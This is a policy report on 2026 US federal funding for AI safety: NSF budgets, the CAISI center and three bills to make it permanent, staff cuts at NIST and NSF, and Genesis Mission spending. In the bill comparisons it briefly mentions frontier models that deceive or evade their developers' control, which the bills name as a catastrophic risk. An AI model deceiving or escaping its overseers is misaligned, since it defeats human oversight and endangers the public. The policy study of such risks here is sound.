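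The fiscal 2027 request includes $50 million for the test beds and $50 million each for two other new programs, according to Hujber, writing for SSTI, a group that promotes regional innovation. Investing in test beds is one of the few instructions in the AI Action Plan that can be matched to a sum at NSF. The $50 million is almost twice what the administration wanted for all of CAISI. NSF describes the test beds as secure, real-world settings for the design, evaluation and deployment of AI, where researchers can build prototypes and bring them to market. Some of the money might pay for safety testing, though the emphasis is on getting products into use.

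### Why claims about safety funding are hard to check

NSF's budget tables give totals for AI, quantum science, biotechnology, manufacturing and nanotechnology, but not for AI safety, interpretability, robustness or evaluation. A grant to study why a language model misleads its users would count toward the AI total, along with grants for crop monitoring and classroom software.

As a result, the published budget is consistent with opposite claims about safety research. A critic could say that the fiscal 2027 request would cut it by two thirds, since the request would cut research in the computing directorate by roughly that much. An official could answer that NSF has put interpretability and control among its priorities and would shield them from the cuts. NSF could also follow the House committee's instruction to prioritize AI without funding any safety research.

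An outsider could try to estimate the figure from the public summaries of individual grants, but the result would depend heavily on which research counts as AI safety. Robustness research, for example, ranges from helping a car recognize a dirty stop sign to preventing a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon. The estimate would also cover only past awards, so no one could use it to check a promise about next year's budget.

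NSF could report what it spends on AI safety research if Congress asked. It already reports its nanotechnology spending across all directorates each year, as part of a research program required by law. The House committee's AI instructions for fiscal 2027, as COSSA describes them, cover workforce training, national security and AI's effects on society, but do not ask NSF to report its safety spending.

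## Bills to give CAISI a permanent budget

No law requires the Commerce Department to keep CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rename or redirect it, as Lutnick did in 2025. In 2026 members of Congress made three main proposals to write it into law: S. 3952 in the Senate, a House discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved in June.

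None of these proposals would guarantee the center a permanent budget. S. 3952 sets no end date for the center, but the section that creates it specifies no funding amount. The discussion draft authorizes $100 million a year and H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million, but the center's legal basis would expire after three years under the draft and five under H.R. 9363.

### How the three versions differ

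Senator Todd Young introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* on 26 February 2026 with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. Young and Cantwell had earlier sought the first $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. The bill would make CAISI mainly a source of voluntary guidance. Its 17 functions would include checking whether existing AI tests work, helping agencies run their own evaluations, and developing ways to label AI-generated content. CAISI would also consult a consortium that includes civil society groups. Lutnick's 2025 description of CAISI left out both the labeling work and the partnership with civil society.

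Under the Senate bill, the center would examine safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run a separate testbed program, which would do most of the hands-on testing for dangerous capabilities. The program would prioritize security risks, including "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", and would consider whether models trained on biological data could help someone cause a pandemic.

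Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their 269-page draft on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists 27 duties for the center, many of them in nearly the same words as the Senate bill. Its largest addition is a licensing system for independent auditors, who would check whether developers of frontier models follow the law and whether their safety plans are adequate. CAISI would issue the licenses, review the auditors' findings and refer cases to the Attorney General. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the center within 15 days of discovering them.

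Obernolte and Trahan's draft is the most explicit about frontier risks. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model could do so by giving help that is not publicly available with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. None of the administration's four policy documents mentions this last risk, loss of control. The draft also defines interpretability to include finding the causes of deceptive behavior in a model.

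H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is much shorter. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with Democrat Valerie Foushee and three Republicans, including Babin, the committee's chair. A U.S. House draft dated two days earlier renames CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives its director eight duties. The center would make voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It would test models from the United States and from foreign adversaries, compare American AI capabilities with theirs, and help the NIST laboratories with voluntary standards. It would have no power to regulate, and no government could regulate companies on the basis of information they give the center.

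The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 29–0 on 25 June. Democrats Bill Foster, Foushee and George Whitesides added work on standards for agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), interpretability, and trends in autonomous AI research (AI systems developing AI with little human direction). Whitesides's addition brings the bill closer to the subject of loss of control, but neither the draft nor the committee's list of amendments uses that term.

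| | S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role for CAISI | Voluntary guidance and testing methods | Guidance, evaluations and licensing of auditors | Evaluations and support for standards |
| Frontier risks named | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus serious crimes without human oversight and evading control | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear; autonomous AI research added in committee |
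| Sum authorized for the center | None in the section that creates it | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Experts hired outside normal pay rules | Raises NIST's limit from 15 to 30 | No limit | Up to 15 |
| Center's legal basis ends | No end date | 3 years after enactment | 5 years after enactment |
| Status | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 | Split into 11 bills | Approved in committee; no House floor vote by 17 September 2026 |

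### Twenty million dollars or a hundred million

At the June committee meeting, Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He argued that the center would have too many responsibilities for the lower sum. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, but said this should be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. Babin also wanted a higher figure, but not one that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

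Both parties wanted more than $20 million, and *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the low number to a procedural rule. The article appeared in Transformer, an AI policy publication funded mainly by the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. Under the rule, an introduced bill cannot authorize more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI. Transformer also reported that the rule stopped amendments before members could formally introduce them. That detail is probably wrong, because the committee's own record lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn. A ceiling would still explain both the round $20 million and Babin's caution.

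The $100 million figure first appeared in the discussion draft, where it was meant to cover licensing auditors and handling incident reports as well as CAISI's testing. H.R. 9363 includes neither of those duties, so that figure does not automatically apply to it. In June, Obernolte argued for the $100 million by citing the number of tasks left in the shorter bill. At the House hearing on 22 July, he went further and said the amount needed "when the dust settles" would be closer to $100 million a year.

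FedScoop reported that Kratsios supported more resources for CAISI in general but did not endorse Obernolte's figure. H.R. 9363 would authorize $8 million less than the $28 million the President requested for fiscal 2027. If the bill became law, appropriators who wanted to limit the center's funding could point to the level its own supporters had set.

On the day it approved H.R. 9363, the committee approved six other bills that would give NIST new AI-related work. NIST would write guidelines for preparing federal data for AI training, templates for documenting models, and methods for measuring data centers' energy and water use. It would also set up a database of AI flaws, support standards for detecting AI-generated content, and expand its workforce programs. The committee's summaries of these bills mention no funding. The House appropriators' fiscal 2027 bill would cut NIST's laboratories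 by about 14 percent.

### What the money would buy

CAISI mainly needs specialist staff, computing power, and secure places to test dangerous capabilities. Staff are the hardest to get because, as Kratsios conceded in July, the private sector pays more.

All three proposals address pay by letting the Commerce Department or NIST hire some experts outside the normal civil service rules. Under the two House texts, the department could pay them up to the Vice President's official salary rate, a little under $300,000 a year. NIST budgeted about $144,000 or $169,000 for most of the posts in its fiscal 2027 request for CAISI, so it could offer considerably more under that ceiling, though perhaps not enough to match a leading AI company.

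The higher rate would also be expensive for a small center. Fifteen experts at the ceiling would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, more than a fifth of H.R. 9363's $20 million. The bill would allow only 15 people at that rate, one fewer than the 16 new AI research scientists, evaluation scientists, research engineers and offensive cyber specialists listed in NIST's request. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that too, because the right number was unclear. The Senate bill's limit of 30 applies to all of NIST, so it would also have to cover fields such as quantum science.

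Lofgren withdrew an amendment that the committee's record describes only as authorizing appropriations and "reimbursement of loans". If these are employees' student loans, the reimbursement would have been another way to make government jobs more attractive.

CAISI would need staff with security clearances, and rooms and computers approved for secret material, to run the classified evaluations in H.R. 9363. The House texts do not specify where these would come from. Under the Senate bill, the testbed program could use the national laboratories' computers and set up classified testbeds there if necessary. The program would have to assess how much computing power AI tests require and look for ways to reduce it. Using the Energy Department's facilities would probably cost CAISI much less than building its own, but CAISI would then have to compete for time with the laboratories' other work.

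Transformer reported that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It put CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund award, which it calls a loan. That implies a British budget of about $90 million, or about $60 million if only the money from Congress counts. The comparison is a journalist's rough, unaudited estimate.

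Even by the lower estimate, a CAISI with $20 million would have about a third of the British institute's funding, and a CAISI with $28 million would have slightly less than half. Obernolte's figure of $100 million would make the two at least comparable, so it looks less extravagant than it does beside CAISI's current budget. The two ratios together also suggest that the British institute spends nearly twice as much per employee. Some of the difference could be spending on computing power, outside research or higher salaries, in which case hiring more people at NIST's usual pay would not close the gap.

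Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, and none from CAISI. This is only indirect evidence of the quality of CAISI's work, because companies choose what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported findings privately.

### Whether CAISI needs power more than money

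A different view is that a larger budget would not fix CAISI's main problem, which is that it can test models but cannot make anyone act on the results. Transformer's main example is the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before Anthropic had to take it offline, but a small group of presidential advisers and cabinet members shaped the decision. According to Transformer, the center's evaluations had little influence on it. The White House had also intervened in CAISI's leadership and publications. On this view, $100 million would improve CAISI's reports, but officials could still ignore them.

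Funding alone may not give CAISI the influence of its British counterpart. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer considers it more influential across government than CAISI. Money may be part of the reason, because officials have more reason to consult an institute that regularly finds flaws others have missed. But the UK institute's influence also comes from personal connections, which Congress cannot provide through appropriations. The institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the British signals intelligence agency has served as its interim director.

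H.R. 9363 would give CAISI modest authority inside the government. The center's director would have a seat in any interagency process on AI policy that the President's executive office convened, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. These provisions respond to the problem that Transformer describes, but officials could easily bypass them. The advisers who decided what to do about Mythos were competing to influence the President, and a legal right to attend formal meetings would do little to include the director in informal ones. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, expected the bill to let CAISI do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

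The government could gain stronger authority over AI models, though not necessarily through CAISI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a system that would let developers voluntarily give the government early access to new models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he introduced on 10 November with New York Republican Mike Lawler. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the National Security Agency (NSA) would review powerful models before release, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do these reviews.

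His bill also shows why an agency that reviews models needs money as well as authority. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could legally release the model anyway, so an agency without enough testers would approve models by default. CAISI would do the same if Congress gave it the job at its present size.

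Part of the reply to the "authority first" view is that testers take time to recruit, so a center that already had them could take on mandatory reviews when Congress was ready to require them. But Congress might never do so, and the money would then have paid for expertise that officials might not use. For the center's immediate work on voluntary testing, though, money is more urgent than authority, because developers have been willing to share models and the center is short of people to test them.

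### Why the authorized sum may never arrive

The same House committee approved a bill to establish a similar center in September 2024, with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among others. That vote is the last action listed on the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) page, and the bill expired with that Congress. H.R. 9363 still uses "artificial intelligence advancement and reliability" as a section heading, but its official purpose mentions only evaluation, whereas the 2024 bill's was to secure American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems.

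H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 will also expire unless Congress passes them before 3 January 2027. As of 17 September, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces of the Great American AI Act for a House vote in December. One piece, the FRONTIER Act, contains the audit and incident-reporting rules and went to a different committee. The draft's plan to override many state AI laws had drawn the most opposition. Democrats then won both chambers in November, which gave them less reason to accept a compromise before January. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

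H.R. 9363 has better prospects in a new Congress than the FRONTIER Act does in its present form, because it does not override state laws and Lofgren wanted to give the center more money. Its sponsors would still have to reintroduce it and start again in committee.

Even if the bill passed, the appropriators could give CAISI less than $20 million, or nothing. They write their bills in a different committee, with a fixed total to divide. For example, the House appropriators' fiscal 2027 bill gives NSF less than 40 percent of the amount Congress authorized in 2022.

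Obernolte and Trahan's draft, unlike H.R. 9363, would let CAISI charge fees to the auditors it licensed and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fees could cover up to the full cost of CAISI's work, and CAISI could spend them without waiting for an appropriation. This would fit the administration's view that industry should bear more of the cost of AI research. CAISI would have to write a rule before it could collect any fees, and if it depended on fees from the companies it tested, it would need strong protection against their influence.

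Some parts of H.R. 9363 would take effect even without extra money. The hiring powers would apply to whatever salaries CAISI could afford, and the director's seat in White House meetings would cost almost nothing. The Commerce Department would also have to report the center's budget to Congress every year, along with any staff shortage that kept the center from doing its job. Published figures for the center's fiscal 2026 budget now range from $10 million to $15 million.

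## What happened to the money after it was enacted

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 appropriations for NIST and NSF on 23 January 2026. By mid-September NSF had made 28 percent fewer grants than at the same point a year earlier, although Congress had kept the agency's budget almost level. NIST had lost more than 700 employees since the start of 2025. CAISI had signed testing agreements with three more AI companies, but it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models.

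### Between the signature and the program

After the President signs a spending law, OMB reviews an agency's spending plan and apportions the money, releasing it in portions, usually by quarter or by project, and sometimes attaching conditions. The agency can then obligate the money, which means committing it through a contract, a grant or its payroll. Payments come later, and for a research grant they can continue for several years.

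Money can be held up at any of these points. OMB can take months to review a plan or hold back part of the money. A hiring freeze can stop an agency from filling jobs it has the money for, and an agency that has lost its grant staff may not review proposals in time. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 generally forbids the White House to withhold appropriated money just because it dislikes the purpose, unless it asks Congress to cancel the funds. The act does little to prevent staff shortages or to stop an agency from moving money from one research program to another.

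### NIST kept its money but lost staff

On 27 March 2026, Szakal and Gates reported that NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan was under executive branch review. The timeline they presented on 16 June still showed the review, with no end date. NIST could keep paying its existing staff in the meantime, so the delay matters most for new work, such as any expansion of AI research under the $55 million floor Congress had set.

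In the March briefing, Szakal and Gates named four areas that NIST would protect from the $13.25 million cut to its laboratory budget: critical and emerging technologies, next-generation communications, cybersecurity and privacy, and measurement services. AI belongs to the first area. Programs outside these four areas would share the cut.

Those other programs had to absorb more than the $13.25 million reduction, because funding for some of the protected work grew. According to NIST's fiscal 2027 submission, quantum science gained $28.0 million in fiscal 2026 and biotechnology gained $16.3 million. If NIST counted both fields the same way in both years, the remaining laboratory programs lost about $57.6 million in total, or nearly 8 percent.

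The loss of staff was proportionally much larger. Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026) used federal personnel data to show that NIST's workforce shrank by 17 percent in the administration's first year. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, which develops tests and standards for computer systems, had lost about 89 people, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The chief of the laboratory's Computer Security Division left in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The division had 95 federal employees that February, more than any other at NIST.

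Congress held the laboratories' budget level in fiscal 2025, so appropriations do not explain these losses. The administration was pushing to shrink the whole federal workforce, and it froze hiring in January 2025, fired many recently hired staff, and offered to keep paying employees for several months if they agreed to resign. Only about 80 departing NIST employees took that offer, by Zhang's count, though the data may be incomplete. The personnel data show no formal layoffs at NIST. New employees made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined, so they replaced few of those who left. A court eventually ruled that the firings of probationary employees across the government were illegal, but it did not require agencies to take many of them back.

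Congress restored most of the money for the 579 laboratory positions the administration had expected to lose in fiscal 2026, but by then more than 700 people had left NIST as a whole. The administration therefore achieved much of the staff reduction it wanted without Congress agreeing to the budget cut.

Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board that the smaller workforce was forcing NIST to choose among its activities. He promised that it would "adequately resource" critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, which favors AI testing over some less prominent work. CyberScoop also reported that the program that checks whether commercial encryption products are safe for federal agencies to buy took an average of 348 days for each of its 30 most recent reviews. The program had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020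 to about six months, which its manager said it had done despite the recent departures.

The hiring freeze is a problem for CAISI, which needs to grow. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to recruit leading AI researchers, and the fiscal 2027 request would add 34 posts. In February 2026 the freeze had no end date. NIST may be able to get exemptions for AI specialists, but each would require another approval before the appropriated money could be used to hire someone.

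### NSF canceled grants, then made fewer new ones

In 2025 the administration canceled more than 1,600 active NSF grants, worth about $1.5 billion. According to The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*, which summarizes a New York Times analysis, the cancellations mainly hit science education and diversity programs. New awards also slowed in 2025, and slowed further in 2026. The 2026 figures below come from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, as reported in APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) and Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026).

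| Date | NSF awards | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Funding for new grants down 51 percent | Ten-year average |
| April 2026 | 613 grants | About five times as many at that point in fiscal 2021–2024, and about three times the money |
| 17 September 2026 | 6,200 grants and $6.3 billion in obligations | 8,600 grants and $8.1 billion in fiscal 2025; more than 10,000 grants in each of the four years before |

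Totals for NSF grants vary with the source and what it includes, so comparisons are safest within a single source. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* cites an administration figure of 7,400 awards for fiscal 2025, but Grant Witness had already counted more than that before the year ended. By Grant Witness's count, NSF caught up somewhat over the summer but remained far behind.

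Part of the shortfall was deliberate. In a memo on 18 June, NSF managers told staff in one unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate that its budget for the year would be 30 percent below the fiscal 2025 level of $260 million. The memo told program managers to withdraw recommended awards still awaiting approval and not to tell researchers about it, van Deelen (2026) reported in *Eos*, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. Other units had similar cuts, including one of $200 million in biology.

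The money seems to have gone to, or been reserved for, large new projects. Unnamed sources suspected the cause was X-Labs, an NSF program to pay independent teams of researchers and engineers to work on problems that suit neither universities nor companies. Congress had not provided money for it in fiscal 2026. X-Labs alone is unlikely to explain cuts this large, because its $1.5 billion is spread over ten years, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that the White House was withholding $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges. That would explain more than half of the $1.8 billion gap between the two years.

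NSF's loss of staff probably explains some of the rest. The agency lost over 30 percent of its employees in the administration's first year. The president of its staff union, quoted by Taylor in 2025, put the loss at a third of about 1,700. AAU reported that some universities had not received awards for proposals that NSF's reviewers had scored highly, and that researchers blamed late payments on the loss of the staff who processed them. Congress bears some responsibility because it cut NSF's operations account by about a fifth, as the President had asked. The long government shutdown in the fall of 2025 probably made matters worse.

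At a June hearing, House Republicans disputed that there was a problem, saying that the total amount NSF had issued was "very commensurate" with earlier years. That is hard to accept, because by mid-September obligations were 22 percent below the previous year's. A better argument is that the money is only late. NSF does not have to return what it hasn't spent by 30 September, and the Grand Research Challenges may eventually fund good science. But a graduate student whose adviser lost a grant in 2026 can't wait for a different competition in 2027. NSF's calls for proposals for fiscal 2027 also anticipate over 30 percent fewer grants in astronomy, chemistry, mathematics and materials research, subject to what Congress provides.

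The legal position is unclear. Daniel Feshbach, in a social media post that van Deelen quotes, pointed to an instruction in the fiscal 2026 appropriations that no NSF directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its fiscal 2024 level. A $200 million cut in biology would almost certainly exceed that limit. Whether NSF has broken the law depends partly on whether the instruction is in the act or in the explanatory statement, which does not bind the agency by itself. The $1 billion is also a difficult case under the Impoundment Control Act, because money that the White House sets aside for another NSF project is arguably redirected rather than withheld. In September a judge ordered an update on how quickly the Education Department's Institute of Education Sciences was spending its research money, but that order did not cover NSF.

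None of these counts separates AI safety research from other fields. The 2025 cancellations concentrated on education and diversity, so they probably hit few safety grants directly. The 2026 slowdown is more concerning because by April it had reached every NSF directorate, including computing. Researchers proposing interpretability work were competing for far fewer awards in fiscal 2026, even though the enacted research budget had not changed.

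### What CAISI did with about $10 million

NIST lists 93 positions for all of its AI work and does not give CAISI's share. CAISI must have far fewer, not counting contractors or people on loan from other agencies. Its staff includes Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Transformer reported that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

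The center's clearest achievement in 2026 was access to American models. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for pre-release evaluations and other research. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Five of the country's leading developers had now agreed to testing. This access costs the government little because the companies volunteer and supply the models, but the center's small budget constrains the testing itself.

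The center's published evaluations mostly concern Chinese models. Transformer's sources said that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research in the summer of 2026, but its work on American models is almost impossible for outsiders to judge because neither the number of models tested nor the results are public. Still, five agreements and several evaluations are a respectable return on a budget of $10 million to $15 million.

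### The setbacks of 2026

The center's leadership and public role changed repeatedly during the year. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table lists the main events and any explanations the government gave.

| 2026 | Event | Government's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the director, Collin Burns, after four days | None reported |
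| May | The Commerce Department took details of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements off its website | None |
| June | The administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments | None reported |
| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months | The post was an interim one from the start |
| October | The White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the center | Coordination problems with the Commerce Department |

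Transformer reported the first three events and attributed the removal of Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, also says that the center's director lost the job within days and that the center had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center and instead pointed to President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report he had commissioned on AI risks.

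Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while he assessed candidates. More than three months later, Raman was still doing both jobs. The temporary appointment plausibly explains why Fall left, but not why the center still had no permanent director in November.

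There is a reasonable case for the October plan. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, says the three officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the center. A White House official said the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. That would address a weakness, since the center had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and Fable. According to the AP, some observers thought the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

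Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Their concern would be weaker if the center still published its results, because outside researchers could check them against their own tests. The AP's account of the new reporting arrangement comes from two anonymous former officials, who described the arrangement as informal. Nobody has publicly shown that the White House changed a finding.

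### What a lack of money explains

CAISI's small budget limits how many people it can employ, how much it can pay them, and how many models it can test thoroughly. It may also explain why companies credit the center with so few discoveries in their safety documents. The administration requested more money for staff, pay, and testing, but the stopgap law has delayed the increase.

A shortage of money does not explain the events in the table. Burns had already taken the job at a government salary when the White House removed him. Taking a page off a website saves nothing, and publishing a finished report costs very little compared with the testing behind it. Security could be a reason to keep some assessments secret, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker, but the center had published unclassified evaluations before. Its silence also conflicts with the Senate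 committee's instruction to publish regular assessments of foreign models, an instruction that appears to have carried over into the final agreement.

Political decisions can also worsen the staff shortage. Kratsios wants specialists to leave better-paid jobs for "tours of duty" in government, but candidates would notice that one director lasted four days and the next lasted three months. A larger appropriation would let NIST offer more of these posts but would not make them more secure.

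The halt in publication also affects how Congress can judge the next appropriation. NIST justified the proposed increase by the number of extra reports CAISI would publish. If the center still cannot publish, it will miss that target even if it gets the money and tests more models.

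## AI spending elsewhere in the federal budget

For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $28.0 million for CAISI, $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the Energy Department, and $46 billion for AI infrastructure at the Pentagon. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these amounts. Other agencies already have much less AI money than the announcements suggest, but still many times CAISI's budget of about $10 million. Most of it pays for using AI, and no agency outside NIST publishes a figure for testing what dangerous people could do with AI models.

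### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up science with AI, had no defined budget when it launched in November 2025 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Energy Department, which leads the program, began with money it already had. In December it announced $320 million for a shared computing platform, scientific AI models and related projects, and in March it offered research teams another $293 million. Most of this money came from the department's regular appropriations, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A 2025 budget law had also given the department $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

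MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reported in July that universities would lead 168 of the winning projects and national laboratories 87. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the Department of Energy awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, probably from the same $293 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes work on fusion, rare earths, chip design, enzymes and particle accelerators. None of the 12 tests AI models for risk. The closest is an Argonne National Laboratory project that uses AI to help write and verify scientific software.

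For fiscal 2027 the administration wanted to give Genesis its own funding. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) requests $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run the program and support new AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, seven by the White House's count. The money would come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. The department's Office of Science, the country's largest supporter of basic research in the physical sciences, would lose $1.1 billion. The department's combined science spending would rise by only 1 percent, so most of the new AI money would replace money for other science.

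Appropriators in both chambers declined the $1.2 billion transfer. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) records that the House Appropriations Committee left it out of its bill, even though the committee listed furthering the Genesis Mission among the bill's achievements. The Senate committee's draft allows up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Darío Gil, the program's director, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". CAISI is therefore not the only program short of money, although the Senate's limit for Genesis is about 17 times what the President requested for CAISI.

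### The $5 billion pledge

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal "commitments" to Genesis from more than 15 agencies. The commitments were not an appropriation. Kovac reported that Kratsios told the House Science Committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that he expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

Only part of the sum has a published breakdown. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the Defense Department would commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, and that NSF would put more than $400 million into 20 test beds and $100 million into datasets. These pledges total about $2 billion. The Defense Department's $1.3 billion depends on a fiscal 2027 budget that Congress has not passed. NSF requested only $50 million for AI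 test beds in fiscal 2027, so its $400 million probably covers several years.

In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, welcomed the earlier $293 million round but worried that it came alongside a proposed 55 percent cut to NSF. His concern applies even more to the July pledge, whose total includes NSF's own money.

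The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 research challenges, from pediatric cancer to the electricity grid. Three concern national threats. In one, six agencies, including NIST and Homeland Security, would use AI to detect unusual biological signals, trace their source and speed up countermeasures. In another, the nuclear weapons agency would use AI to trace nuclear material and bomb debris to their origin. Both could limit the damage if someone used an AI model to help make a weapon, but neither would reveal whether a model can give that help. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, said his agency's part in Genesis is to apply AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity.

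### Pentagon infrastructure and export controls

The $46 billion is by far the largest AI figure in the fiscal 2027 budget and among the least likely to become law in its original form. The administration placed it in a $350 billion defense package that it wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. The money would pay for government-owned AI infrastructure, which usually means data centers and their chips.

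House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported. Senate Republicans moved about $69 billion of the package into their draft of the regular defense bill, but the items MeriTalk describes are mostly munitions, missile defense and drones. By November, Senate Republicans were open to negotiating defense money with Democrats instead of passing it on a party-line vote, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a summary alongside Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Republicans will no longer be able to pass the money alone once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

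Within the Commerce Department, export controls receive more funding than CAISI. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts sales of sensitive technology abroad, including advanced AI chips. It received $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The administration requested $215 million more for fiscal 2027, and Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans included $414.2 million in their November draft, most of the total request.

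BIS also polices exports unrelated to AI. According to MeriTalk, the White House budget office said the increase would pay for new special agents to investigate the theft of American innovation, and would support trade investigations into imports such as semiconductors. No published figure separates BIS's AI work from its other work. Still, the Senate draft would raise the bureau's budget by $179.2 million, more than six times the amount requested for CAISI the same year.

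### Testing for weapons and cyber risks in other agencies

CAISI is supposed to develop its evaluation methods with the national security agencies, whose weapons specialists it could not replace at any plausible budget. Some of the government's spending on AI risk must therefore be in those agencies' accounts.

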